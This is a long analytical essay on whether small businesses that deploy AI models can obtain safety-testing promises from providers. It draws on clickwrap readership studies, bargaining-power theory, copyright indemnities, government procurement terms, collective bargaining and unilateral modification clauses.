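The 2009 study left out companies that made buyers click "I agree", which is how the chatbot firm contracts. *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2011) added 25 such companies to the 56 sellers from the earlier sample. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that drafts model rules, had recently recommended clickwraps for software sold online, hoping that clearer disclosure would create an informed minority.

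Clickwraps barely changed how many people read the terms. Of the 25 companies, 22 put a link to the licence beside the "I agree" button. Of the 381 shoppers who began to pay on these sites, 2 opened the link, although all had to confirm that they agreed. Marotta-Wurgler compared clickwraps with optional links in six ways and found that readership was on average 0.36 percentage points higher with clickwraps, or one extra reader per 278 shoppers. Most of that difference disappeared after she allowed for differences between companies, products and shoppers.

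The other three companies displayed the full licence in a box on the payment page, so every buyer saw some of it. Typical buyers spent only about a minute on that page, and they also had to enter details such as their name, address and card number in that time.

A click therefore makes a contract enforceable without informing the customer. The software company PC Pitstop once hid a reward offer in its licence for anyone who read that far. Four months passed before a user claimed the $1,000, according to *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*.

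The hypothesis also depends on people who dislike the terms going elsewhere. In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler reports that shoppers who read the licence were just as likely to buy when its terms were more one-sided. If that is right, the effective value of s is close to zero even among readers. But readers are so rare that the comparison must rest on few people and could easily miss a moderate effect.

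In contrast, *Blind Consent?* (Plaut and Bartlett, 2011) suggests that the length of online agreements is a real obstacle. Plaut and Bartlett first asked 182 students why they skipped such agreements. Common answers were that they were too long, were all the same, and left no choice but to accept. The researchers then built a mock music website and varied its agreement to counter such beliefs. Shortening the agreement improved understanding and led more students to reject the terms. The experiment probably overstates how many buyers would leave, because students lose nothing by leaving a mock website, whereas real shoppers have usually already chosen a product.

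### From households to small firms

All this evidence concerns consumers or students, and most of it is more than a decade old. Nobody seems to have tracked in the same way whether small businesses read the terms they accept. About a third of the software sellers in the 2009 sample aimed their main product at larger businesses, but the researchers did not report separate reading rates for those sellers, and the panel consisted mainly of people at home.

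Small firms have some reasons to read more. The chatbot firm pays $3,600 a year, while the median price of the sellers' main products was about $64. It also answers to the shops it serves, so it could lose clients over a bad clause. In the clickstream data, people looking at more expensive software were somewhat more likely to open the licence, although the pattern reversed among those who began to pay. The American Law Institute's drafters expected business users to read more than consumers, but had not tested this assumption.

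Other considerations suggest that small firms behave much like households. Schwartz and Wilde worried less about business markets because many firms employ buying specialists, but a ten-person firm has none and probably has no lawyer. Diedrich, the tax preparer in the TaxWise case, was also a business user, and by his own account he just clicked through. People may also be less likely to read a well-known company's terms. Shoppers were less likely to open the licences of companies with large revenues, perhaps because they trusted those companies, but more likely to open those of publicly listed companies.

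A survey would not settle who reads the terms, because people overstate how much they read. Bakos and colleagues describe a survey of 147 students in which 60% claimed to read or skim at least parts of standard contracts before a transaction. When researchers observed shoppers' behavior, the figure was closer to 0.1%.

Small firms plausibly read terms several times as often as households, and perhaps much more often. If they read 25 times as often as a population with a 0.2% reading rate, 5% of them would be informed. In the earlier example with a $10 margin, that would be just enough to support the $0.50 term.

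But reading is worthwhile only if it might change what the reader does. Suppose the firm's owner needs three hours to read one provider's main agreement, usage policy and data addendum, and values her time at $60 an hour. Comparing three providers would cost $540 in time. If she were looking for a promise to test models before release, she would probably find none. She would then choose on price and quality, as she would have without reading. Uniform terms make reading pointless, so few customers read them, and providers have little reason to offer different ones.

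### What happens when the large customers leave

Many of the provider's other customers are far larger than the chatbot firm, and some employ lawyers to read contracts. A few careful large buyers could protect thousands of small ones, because sellers care about how much money they would lose, not how many customers would leave. When customers spend very different amounts, s should therefore measure the informed customers' share of spending (strictly, of the seller's margin).

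Customers who read the terms can protect the rest only while both groups buy on the same terms, and larger customers often buy on different ones. In the mass transactions that Schwartz and Wilde had in mind, a shop could not sort its customers this way. A model provider can do so easily because customers who spend a lot, or who have lawyers, contact the sales team themselves.

An invented provider shows how much this matters. It has $100 million a year in revenue from three groups of customers:

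- 10,000 small firms that spend $3,600 each, of which 0.2% (20 firms) read the terms
- 200 mid-sized firms that spend $50,000 each, all of which read them
- 20 large companies that spend $2.7 million each, all of which read them

The table shows what happens as the larger customers move to separate contracts.

| Customers on the standard terms | Their total spending | Spending by those who read | Informed share |
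|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups | $100 million | $64.1 million | 64% |
| Small and mid-sized firms | $46 million | $10.1 million | 22% |
| Small firms only | $36 million | $72,000 | 0.2% |

While everyone buys on the same terms, the provider will accept a good term that costs up to 64% of its margin. Once only small firms remain on those terms, the limit falls to 0.2%, because the careful customers have moved to other contracts, not because anyone has become more careless. If the provider's margin is half its revenue, it earns $1,800 a year from each small firm and will spend at most $3.60 of that on better terms. A provider that kept mid-sized firms on its click-through terms would still face serious pressure to offer better terms.

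Safety testing favours small firms more than free support does, because support costs more with each customer, while a test of a new model costs the same whether ten firms or ten thousand use it. The provider should therefore compare the total cost of testing with the total margin it would lose if the readers left. In the example, that margin is about $32 million with all three groups on the standard terms, $5 million without the large companies, and $36,000 with only the small firms. A testing programme that cost $1 million a year would be worth promising in the first two cases but not in the third.

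Large developers already test their models for their own reasons, so a promise to keep testing might add little expense. The main drawbacks would be possible claims from customers and less freedom to skip or shorten a test when a competitor is about to release a model. That loss of freedom could matter a great deal to developers. If it doesn't, the absence of such promises suggests that very few customers on the standard terms are asking for them.

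The hypothesis also assumes that large and small buyers want the same things. Both want data security and reliability, but a bank with its own testing team may care more about access for its testers than about the provider's general promise to test. The chatbot firm has no such team, so it would rely more on that promise.

### The copyright indemnities of 2023

At least one improvement in providers' standard terms looks like a success for informed buyers. In October 2023, most of the terms the Future of Life Institute compared required customers to indemnify providers. Within about three months, OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised to protect business customers against copyright claims.

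Other companies had moved first. Adobe offered an indemnity to enterprise customers of its image generator, Firefly, in June 2023. Microsoft said in September that it would defend commercial customers of its Copilot assistants if copyright holders sued them over outputs, and Google made a similar promise to cloud customers in October. OpenAI announced its "Copyright Shield" in November, covering the business version of ChatGPT and its API. Anthropic added protection to its commercial terms, effective January 2024.

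Microsoft said it made its promise because customers had asked about the risk. The order of events supports this account, since Adobe and Microsoft started with enterprise or commercial customers, whose legal departments were the most likely to ask who would pay if a copyright holder sued. Customers could learn about the risk without reading a contract, because artists, authors and Getty Images had all brought well-publicised lawsuits against AI companies that year. The providers also advertised their promises, so buyers could compare them without reading the terms.

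The protection reached the chatbot firm because OpenAI and Anthropic sell API access to firms of all sizes under published terms. Once the promise was in those terms, it also covered a firm that paid $300 a month. The hypothesis predicts this outcome, although much of the effect it attributes to readers came from news coverage and sales announcements.

The protection spread unevenly. Google had already promised it to its cloud customers but left it out of its 2024 terms for the Gemini API. It was also rare among the products that Newman and Sawicki studied, which were mostly for consumers. Small customers benefited mainly where they bought under the same terms as larger ones.

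The indemnity's low cost probably helped. If one API customer in 100,000 faced a copyright suit each year and each defence cost $500,000, the indemnity would cost $5 per customer a year, or about 0.28% of the $1,800 margin in the example. That is slightly above the 0.2% limit for a group of only small firms, so a few worried mid-sized customers would be enough to justify it. These figures are illustrative, but the real cost may also have been low, because a provider that copyright holders are already suing over its training data has to prepare many of the same arguments for its own defence.

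Could buyers win a promise of safety testing in the same way? There are reasons to doubt it:

- A copyright holder can sue the customer, so the customer has a direct reason to ask for protection. If the chatbot leaks a shopper's address, the shopper bears much of the harm, and she does not choose the model.
- A customer can easily tell whether the provider has kept its promise to pay for lawyers. It usually cannot tell whether the provider ran a test. Schwartz and Wilde used the term "credence" for qualities that a buyer cannot judge even after use, such as whether a car really needed a repair, and noted that no theory of their kind dealt with them.
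- An indemnity lets the provider train and release models as it likes and pay if something goes wrong. A testing promise would limit what it could release and when.

The copyright case suggests how a safety term might spread. If a widely reported accident led to lawsuits against deployers, corporate lawyers might ask for protection, and providers might then add it to their standard terms. Judging by the copyright case, though, providers would be more likely to offer to pay for the consequences than to commit to particular tests.

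### Sellers who are kinder than their contracts

Even if almost nobody reads the terms, sellers might treat customers better than the terms require. Posner and Bebchuk (2006), in *One-Sided Contracts in Competitive Consumer Markets*, show how harsh terms can arise in a competitive market even when buyers understand them. Courts cannot see everything that happens between a seller and a customer, so a balanced term may protect dishonest customers along with honest ones. If the seller cares more about its reputation than customers do about theirs, giving the seller the stronger legal position can be safer, because the seller can then reject unreasonable complaints and still satisfy fair ones.

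Johnston (2006) argues in *The Return of Bargain* that companies write strict terms and let their staff make exceptions, for example with hospital bills, credit cards and shop returns. He thinks that requiring companies by law to be generous would leave both them and their customers worse off, because staff could no longer save exceptions for those who deserved them.

Something similar may happen in model access, where a provider might refund credits after an outage or restore an account it suspended by mistake, even if its terms do not require it to. The argument also applies to safety, since OpenAI tests its models although its business terms do not expressly require it to. A customer who judged the company only by its contract would underestimate how much safety work it does.

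But leniency works better for refunds than for safety. It usually begins with a complaint, and a customer cannot complain about a missing test it doesn't know about. The seller's reputation suffers only if other people learn what it did, and they are no more likely than the customer to learn that a test never took place. Refunding a month's fees also would not undo a leak.

Johnston limits the argument. He distinguishes performance terms, such as payment dates, from "breakdown" terms, which settle where and how the parties resolve a dispute once cooperation has failed. Companies often relax performance terms, but they do not mean to relax breakdown terms, because by the time those apply, neither side expects to gain from the relationship. An arbitration clause is clearly a breakdown term. A liability cap is not quite one, but it also matters mainly once the parties are in dispute. If a leak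 costs the chatbot firm its biggest client and the firm claims $50,000 from the provider, it can hardly count on the provider to ignore the cap.

*Consumer Protection without Law*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes the idea to its extreme in a thought experiment. It describes standard contracts that bind consumers to every clause but leave businesses free to break their promises. The ten-person firm is already in a fairly similar position on safety. It owes the provider detailed duties, but for testing it relies mostly on the provider's own incentives to be careful. Those incentives may be strong, but a provider under commercial pressure can change its testing practices without breaking any promise to the firm.

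### Software that reads the contract

AI tools could weaken the main obstacle to the informed-minority hypothesis. Bakos and colleagues concluded that this obstacle was the effort of reading and understanding licences, since opening them was already easy. A chatbot can summarise a long agreement in seconds and compare it with a competitor's. The owner who would have spent nine hours on three providers' contracts might spend ten minutes. If such tools raised the share of informed small firms in the invented example from 0.2% to 10%, the provider could justify spending up to $180 a year per firm on better terms, instead of $3.60.

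A free reading tool has failed to change behaviour before. By 2007 a program called EULAlyzer could scan a software licence and flag worrying clauses. In Bakos and colleagues' data, two shoppers downloaded it. Marotta-Wurgler noted that most software shoppers did not know it existed. Modern AI assistants have a large advantage because many small firms already use them for other work and would only need to ask one more question.

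Small firms also need accurate answers. ConductAtlas can count the sentences that change in an update, which no small firm would do by hand, but it also puts some clauses in the wrong category. A similar mistake about a safety promise could lead a firm to choose a provider for protection that the terms do not give. The AI assistant a firm uses to compare terms may also come from one of the companies being compared, which is a reason for care even without evidence of bias.

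Nobody seems to have repeated the clickstream research since AI assistants became common, so it is still unknown how often small firms use them to check terms, or switch provider as a result. Marotta-Wurgler found that readers bought just as often whatever the licence said, so making terms easier to read may not change what firms buy. Firms also benefit from the easier reading only if they find a better offer. At present, an assistant asked which provider promises to test each new model would probably report that none of the three does.

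That could change quickly if one provider offered better terms than the others. A provider that added a testing promise to its standard terms today could expect few small customers to notice. If many of them routinely asked an AI assistant to compare contracts, the promise could win business, and competitors would have a reason to match it.

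## Why small deployers cannot negotiate, and how buyers gain leverage

Suppose the owner of the chatbot firm does read the terms, notices that nobody promises to test the model, and emails the provider to ask for that promise. She will probably get a form reply, for at least three possible reasons. The provider may have market power, bargaining with a firm this small may cost more than its business is worth, or buyers may be unable to tell a good offer from a bad one. People often call all three "unequal bargaining power", but they need different remedies.

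### Three explanations for one-sided terms

The market-power explanation goes back to *Contracts of Adhesion* (1943), in which the law professor Friedrich Kessler argued that strong firms typically write the standard contracts. The weaker party often cannot shop around, he wrote, because the seller is a monopolist or all its competitors use the same clauses. Kessler accepted that standard contracts save money and that customers may share the savings, but he feared that large companies would use them to impose a "new feudal order." His point about competitors applies to the market for AI models, where the main providers have very similar standard terms.

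However, sellers without market power can end up with the same clauses. The invented provider from the last section earns $1,800 a year from each of its 10,000 small customers. If negotiating with one of them took five hours of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour, the provider would spend $2,000, more than it earns from that customer in a year. If it negotiated with all of them, it would also have to keep track of thousands of different promises every time it released a model. A provider with 2% of the market would refuse to negotiate just as quickly as a monopolist. The expense and work of negotiating explain why the terms are uniform but not why they are harsh, since a generous standard contract would be no harder to administer.

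The information explanation comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), in which George Akerlof showed that buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones offer an average price, which drives the owners of good cars out of the market. Similarly, a carefully tested model and a carelessly tested one may look alike through an API, so the careful provider cannot charge more. The owner of the chatbot firm could read both contracts in full and still not know which provider was more careful.

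If small deployers cannot negotiate because providers have market power, more competitors should soften the terms. If they cannot negotiate because it costs too much, more competitors won't help, but one negotiation on behalf of thousands of firms might. And if buyers cannot judge quality, neither remedy will improve safety much until somebody they trust checks the models.

### Why even a monopolist might offer good terms

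Many economists doubt that market power produces bad terms. Suppose the chatbot firm would pay up to $3,600 a year for access, or up to $3,800 if the provider promised to test the model, and that the promise costs the provider $50 per customer. A monopolist already charging $3,600 could add the promise, charge $3,800, and earn $150 more. In general, when a term is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller, the seller gains the difference by including it. On this view, a monopolist exploits its customers through the price and has no reason to worsen the other terms. Richard Posner and Alan Schwartz made versions of this argument in the 1970s.

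Florencia Marotta-Wurgler tested whether sellers with more market power impose harsher terms in *Competition and the Quality of Standard Form Contracts* (2008). She scored 647 software licences from many product markets by how far their terms departed from the default rules of American sales law, which apply when a contract is silent. Sellers in concentrated markets imposed much the same terms as sellers in competitive ones, and she found little sign that sellers with larger market shares were harsher.

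This counts against Kessler, but it could mean either that monopolists offer terms as good as everyone else's, because Posner and Schwartz were right, or that competitive sellers offer terms as bad as a monopolist's, because hardly any buyer looks at them. Her later clickstream research makes the second reading more likely. Her scores measured terms such as warranties and limits on use, so they provide little direct evidence about safety.

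The market for AI models looks competitive on price. *Anthropic*, a profile by the technology research firm Sacra, reports Anthropic's estimate that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Customers notice the price of a million words but have no comparable figure for how carefully the provider tested the model.

### When the economists' reply fails for safety

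The reply assumes that buyers know what a term is worth, which is doubtful for testing, and that they are alike. Michael Spence showed in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975) that a monopolist chooses quality to suit its most hesitant customers, because they will leave if the price rises. For example, 50 firms that run chatbots for clinics might each pay $5,000 a year for access and another $600 for a testing promise, while 50 firms that write product descriptions might each pay $3,600 and another $20. The promise costs the provider $100 per customer.

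If the provider must offer everyone the same deal, it earns most by charging $3,600 and serving all 100 customers. Adding the promise would let it raise the price by only $20 before the product-description firms left, so it would lose $80 per customer, even though the promise is worth $310 to the average customer, about three times its cost. The provider can avoid that loss by selling the promise separately at a higher price. Everyone who uses the model would then benefit from a test that the clinics' suppliers had paid for, although only those suppliers could complain if the provider skipped it.

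The problem is more serious when the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose testing for leaks would prevent $500 of expected harm a year for each deployer, with $50 of that harm falling on the chatbot firm as lost business and $450 on shoppers. The test costs $100 per deployer, so it is worth running. But a perfectly informed chatbot firm would pay only $50 extra for it, so the provider would leave it out, even in a fiercely competitive market. Extra bargaining power wouldn't help either, because the firm would use it to get a lower price.

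Liability can change this calculation. If shoppers could recover more than about 11% of their losses from the chatbot firm, the test would be worth more than $100 to the firm, which would then have a reason to ask for it. But this works only for harms the firm could pay for. A ten-person company that would go bankrupt over a $1 million claim has little reason to pay for protection against a $50 million one.

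### Which customers Anthropic depends on

Anthropic amended its filing for a stock-market listing on November 2, 2026. As of September 30, more than 11,900 customers had each spent $100,000 or more over the previous year, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. More than 1,900 of them had spent over $1 million, and about 250 over $10 million. The customers above $100,000 brought in 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller ones brought in the rest, according to Sacra. That is roughly $230 per smaller customer, so many must be individual subscribers. The chatbot firm, at $3,600, would spend far more than that average but still account for only about one ten-millionth of Anthropic's revenue.

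Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although none supplied more than 10%. On average, each of the five spent as much as some 600,000 chatbot firms would have. In 2025, just two customers supplied nearly a quarter of revenue, according to *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026), which relays a Reuters report on a draft of the filing.

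Customers of that size can threaten to leave. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or end the agreement with little or no notice, while Anthropic must pay for much of its computing regardless. The company has therefore been steering large customers towards multi-year deals that they cannot cancel, with minimum spending, in exchange for lower prices. The contracts are private, so some may also contain safety promises.

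Some customers certainly ask for them. In their account for the IAPP, the Goodwin lawyers Charkoudian and Tene list what buyers request in the "AI addenda" that they attach to contracts with AI vendors:

- a commitment that the system is fit for its purpose and free of material defects
- human oversight, with the power to override a decision
- notice of any issue that affects the system's reliability, safety or security
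- sometimes a model card, a document much like OpenAI's system cards

The request for notice is close to the hypothetical promise to report a failed test within 15 days. The lawyers do not say how often vendors agree to this request, or whether any frontier developer has done so.

The chatbot firm's own clients may also ask it to sign such addenda. If a large retailer hires the firm and asks for notice of every safety issue, the firm can pass on only what it knows, and its provider owes it no such notice. It must then lose the client or make a promise it may be unable to keep. Upgrading to a better tier may not be practical either, because even the self-service version of Anthropic's Enterprise plan starts at 20 seats, twice the number of people in the firm.

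### What the US government's leverage buys

US federal agencies can buy OpenAI's services through a purchasing schedule, a catalogue of offers whose terms the government's central purchasing agency has already approved. In an earlier agreement for the schedule, OpenAI accepted that material updates to its policies would apply to an agency only if the agency agreed to them or the law required them. Starting to use a new service also counted as agreement.

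The version approved in April 2026 goes further in some respects. OpenAI cannot make a material change to the agreement until both sides have signed. It needs an agency's express consent before materially reducing the services, and it must generally keep performing during a dispute, though it may suspend access in a security emergency. Customers who click through the ordinary terms have no comparable veto. Even small federal agencies can get one, since the Marine Mammal Commission, which has about as many staff as the chatbot firm, could order on the same terms as the Treasury.

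The government's size surely helped it win these terms, but so did its own rules. OpenAI's government addendum changes some of its usual clauses because, the company explains, they are "inconsistent with procurement laws and regulations". Federal officials may not commit money that Congress has not approved, for example, so they cannot accept an open-ended indemnity. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who is unable to concede can be in a stronger position, because the other side must give way or lose the deal.

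Schools show that such rules can help even small buyers. Under Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, every public school automatically receives an addendum. It delays material changes to the terms until the school's next order or renewal, and it removes the arbitration clause where state law forbids it. A private school of the same size gets the terms "without modification". Neither school negotiates, and the difference comes from the public school's legal status.

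These terms do not cover how a provider tests its models, and the government version keeps OpenAI's warranty disclaimer and liability cap. The agency's veto over policy updates would protect a safety promise if the contract contained one, but as written it mainly protects the agency against new restrictions. If OpenAI discovered a dangerous use of its models in June and banned it, an agency that had agreed to the policies in March might not have to comply until it accepted the change or renewed its contract.

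### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A much sharper conflict over usage limits began in early 2026. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers, but still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon (now called the Department of War), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on February 26. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion, reports that on March 3 Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered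 Claude removed within 180 days.

Anthropic went to court, and on September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the Pentagon two to one, finding "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with a California federal court's decision on a parallel designation (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to do so. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant a rehearing because it had overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

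The usage limits were duties on the customer, unlike the obligations a small deployer might want from a provider, but they were also meant to protect people outside the contract. The Pentagon, as the buyer, wanted them removed. One can defend its position by arguing that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools within the law. Even on that view, the dispute shows that a strong buyer presses for what it wants, which may not be more safety.

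The Pentagon's leverage came from its power to exclude Claude from its contractors' work, not from its spending. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the department had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or about $25 million a quarter, while Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.7 billion. An ordinary customer of that size could have left with little effect on Anthropic. After the ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A small deployer with a defence contractor among its clients might therefore have to change provider over a clause it had no part in negotiating.

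### Negotiating once for many buyers

American school districts have found a way to share the work of negotiating. In 2020 the Student Data Privacy Consortium, a network of school officials and companies, published the National Data Privacy Agreement, a model contract between a district and a technology vendor. It bars the vendor from selling student data or using it for targeted advertising, and requires prompt notice of a data breach. On an optional page, the vendor can offer the same terms to other districts. Once one district has the vendor's signature on that page, others, typically in the same state, can join by signing it themselves. A rural district with no lawyer can thus use terms negotiated by a city district's lawyers.

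The agreement covers privacy and does not require vendors to test AI models. Anthropic includes its own data agreement with its school terms, promising to report a security breach within 48 hours and to let a school audit its data controls at the school's expense. These duties are real and checkable, but they too concern data. Schools also have advantages that chatbot firms lack. They do not compete with one another, their needs are similar, and student-privacy laws require them to insist on certain terms.

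Still, the joining page would suit small deployers. A trade association could draft a safety addendum and persuade one large member to get a provider to sign it, and the other members could then join. The provider would negotiate only once, which removes the cost objection, but it might still not want to make the promise.

### Collective bargaining with permission

Competing firms that agree on what terms to accept from a supplier may break competition law. Australia has removed much of that risk for small firms. Since June 2021, businesses with a turnover below A$10 million have been allowed to negotiate as a group with a supplier or customer after sending a short notice to the competition regulator. The chatbot firm would almost certainly qualify. But the exemption does not cover a collective boycott, and the supplier may refuse to negotiate.

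The best-known recent example of small Australian firms bargaining with large technology companies involved news. In 2021 the regulator separately authorised Country Press Australia, an association of regional newspaper publishers, to bargain jointly with Google and Facebook, and its members obtained payment deals. Parliament had just passed a law that let the government force the platforms into arbitration if they did not pay publishers, which surely made the platforms more willing to negotiate. No group of small firms seems to have used either procedure to seek safety terms from an AI provider.

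A group of a thousand chatbot firms would together spend $3.6 million a year, which would place it among Anthropic's 1,900 or so customers spending more than $1 million. It would take about 2,800 firms to reach the top 250. Spending at this level is enough to get a meeting with the sales team, but perhaps not enough to change how the company releases models. The group's members might well prefer a 10% discount to a testing promise that mainly benefits shoppers outside the group.

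### Buying through a cloud company

A small firm can also use Claude through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These resellers are large enough to bargain with the developer, and they can offer the terms they obtain to every customer, from a bank to a ten-person firm. The clearest gain so far is in privacy. Charkoudian and Tene quote Microsoft's assurance to customers who use OpenAI's models through its cloud that their prompts are "NOT available to OpenAI" and are not used to improve OpenAI's models.

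A reseller could also refuse to list any model whose developer would not promise certain tests, and pass that promise on to its customers. There is no public sign that any of the three has done this in a form that small customers could enforce. The resellers also have conflicting interests. Google, for instance, invests in Anthropic, competes with it, and expects at least $121.3 billion from it for cloud computing. A reseller in that position would probably be reluctant to start a dispute over a clause that few cloud customers have asked for.

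### Insurers as the expert buyer

Insurance deals most directly with buyers' ignorance, because an insurer sees many claims and can learn which precautions work. The insurer also has a stake in preventing harm to outsiders, since it pays when they sue its customers. After a wave of ransomware claims around 2021, for example, many cyber insurers refused to cover businesses that did not require a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone.

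Insurers have started to do something similar with AI. AIUC, an American startup launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with a standard that calls for regular independent testing. Of all these routes, this comes closest to safety. But the tests examine the product a company sells, such as its chatbot, and would reach the underlying model only indirectly. The duty to test falls on the insured company, not on OpenAI or Anthropic. Some larger insurers have instead sought to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies, which leaves deployers with the risk and no expert on their side.

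An insurer could put pressure on providers by charging deployers more for using a poorly tested model. It would need test results it could compare across models, and enough policyholders for a provider to notice. No insurer appears to have won a testing promise for its policyholders this way.

### Switching to another model

Large customers do switch providers. The coding tool company Cursor was one of Anthropic's most important customers in 2025, and VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins* warned that it could easily change provider. Cursor has since built its own coding model, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Moonshot. Spellbook, which sells contract review software, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal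 product. Sacra, which reports both moves, says open-weight models give companies like Cursor more control over costs and over how the model behaves. Safety terms do not feature in either case.

Control over the model's behaviour could help with safety, though. A downloaded model does not change until its user replaces it, so a firm that has tested the model for leaks can rely on the result for as long as it keeps the same model and setup. But developers of open-weight models usually disclaim responsibility for them, and anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away. The firm would have to do the testing itself, and a company that spends $300 a month on AI is unlikely to have anyone who knows how. It would probably also rent access from a hosting company instead of running the model itself, most likely on standard terms accepted with a click.

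## What happens to a promise the provider can change alone

A provider that adds a testing promise to its standard terms could probably remove it a month later. Nearly all standard contracts for AI services contain a unilateral modification clause, which lets the provider change the contract without the customer's agreement. The clause usually covers the provider's own duties as well as the customer's.

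### How the clauses work

Anthropic may update its commercial terms at any time. An update takes effect 30 days after Anthropic posts it on a web page or the customer otherwise receives notice. Updates that respond to a change in the law take effect immediately. Changes do not apply retroactively, so a customer would probably keep any claim over a breach that happened under the old terms. Any other amendment needs both sides' signatures, so the chatbot firm cannot change the terms by itself, but it can end the contract at any time by giving notice.

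OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has a more elaborate clause. OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice of an update if it decides, "in its sole judgment", that the update materially affects the customer's rights or obligations. The notice can be shorter if the law requires the update. All other updates take effect the day OpenAI posts them. Continued use after that counts as acceptance. The chatbot firm's software sends shoppers' questions to the model all night, so the firm could accept new terms before anyone there has read them.

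A customer who objects to an update may stop using the service or end the agreement under its termination section. But that section lets a customer terminate only if OpenAI has committed a serious breach and failed to fix it, or has become insolvent or closed down. A permitted update is none of these, so in practice the customer can only stop using the service. Under OpenAI's older *Business terms*, customers who had not committed to a fixed period could leave at any time by deleting their account.

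Larger customers are better protected from changes because they buy through an order form that both sides sign. OpenAI's updates do not apply to order forms signed before it announced them, unless the update is needed to comply with the law. The agreement defines "Order Form" to include OpenAI's purchase page, but this protection expressly excludes "an automated ordering page". So a retailer that signed a two-year order form in January keeps January's terms when OpenAI rewrites them in June, while the chatbot firm, which bought online, does not. OpenAI kept this exception in the version it agreed with the US government in April 2026, so the current commercial agreement probably has it too.

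Even the retailer's protection has a gap that matters for safety. An update that relates to a service or feature launched after the signature applies as soon as the customer first uses that service. A promise to test new models covers models that do not exist when the customer signs, so OpenAI could argue that an update removing the promise for a new model binds the retailer from its first request to that model.

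### When the provider deletes the promise

Suppose a provider promises, in one sentence of its terms, to check each new model for leaks of personal data before release, using a named test, the "leak test". The ten-person firm chose the provider because of this promise and repeated it in its own contracts with online shops. On March 1 the provider posts new terms without the sentence.

Under Anthropic's rules, the promise would last until March 31. The provider would be in breach if it released an untested model on March 20, but not if it waited until April 2. So at any time, the firm can count on the promise for only the next 30 days. Under OpenAI's rules, the end date would depend on whether OpenAI considered the deletion to be material. If it regarded the leak test as an internal matter that gave customers no important right, the promise would end on March 1.

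The owner may not notice at all. If she does, she can do three things:

- **Object.** The provider has no duty to reply, and her email changes nothing in the contract.
- **Stay.** This costs nothing at first, but she must tell the shops that the test is no longer guaranteed, or go on making a promise she cannot support.
- **Leave.** Her staff would have to connect the software to another model, rewrite the instructions and repeat their own checks. If that took 40 hours at $60 an hour, it would cost $2,400, or eight months of fees.

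She might also lose any prepaid credit. OpenAI's 2026 agreement, as quoted by ConductAtlas, makes fees non-refundable unless the law or the agreement provides otherwise. The right OpenAI gives customers to leave after a cut in functionality would not help her, because the chatbot would work as before.

In the earlier example about leaks, testing saved the firm $50 a year. At that rate, a $2,400 move to a new provider would take 48 years to pay for itself, even if the new provider promised the same test, which none of the three big providers does. The owner would stay, and the provider could predict that. She would also have no claim over the deleted promise, since she had clicked to accept terms that let the provider delete it.

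### Changes that leave the sentence in place

The provider could also defeat the promise by changing a policy that the contract incorporates. OpenAI's and Anthropic's service-specific terms override their main agreements if the two conflict. A provider could therefore keep the sentence about the leak test and add a line to its service terms exempting, say, small models or urgent updates.

These secondary documents change often. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms* (2026) records changes on June 2, June 13 and September 11, and OpenAI updated the document again on November 13. Some of these changes added sections on new products irrelevant to a shopping chatbot, such as a free learning hub and financial tools, but the chatbot's owner would have to read them to know that.

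OpenAI's agreement is also unclear about which version of the policies binds a customer. Its definition of "OpenAI Policies" refers to the version in force at the customer's latest purchase or renewal, which seems to fix the policies until the next one. Yet the modification clause lets OpenAI update the same policies by posting them, and continued use counts as acceptance. An arbitrator might rule in the customer's favour because OpenAI wrote both passages, but a small firm could hardly rely on that.

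Moving a duty out of the main agreement makes the duty easier to change. OpenAI's older *Business terms* listed its security duties, including regular risk assessments and multi-factor login for employees. The 2025 agreement replaced the list with a promise to follow a separate "Security Measures" document, which OpenAI may update. That document may well be as demanding, but the customer's right to leave after a material weakening lasts only five business days from the update. An owner who finds out on the sixth business day has lost the right, whereas a federal agency's five days start when it learns of the change.

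The provider can also change the model without changing any document. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The share of sensitive questions that the model answered directly fell from 21% to 5%, which probably made it safer. The share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the newer version put formatting marks around the code. A business's software built on the March version could have broken in June, although OpenAI needed no contract amendment to make the change.

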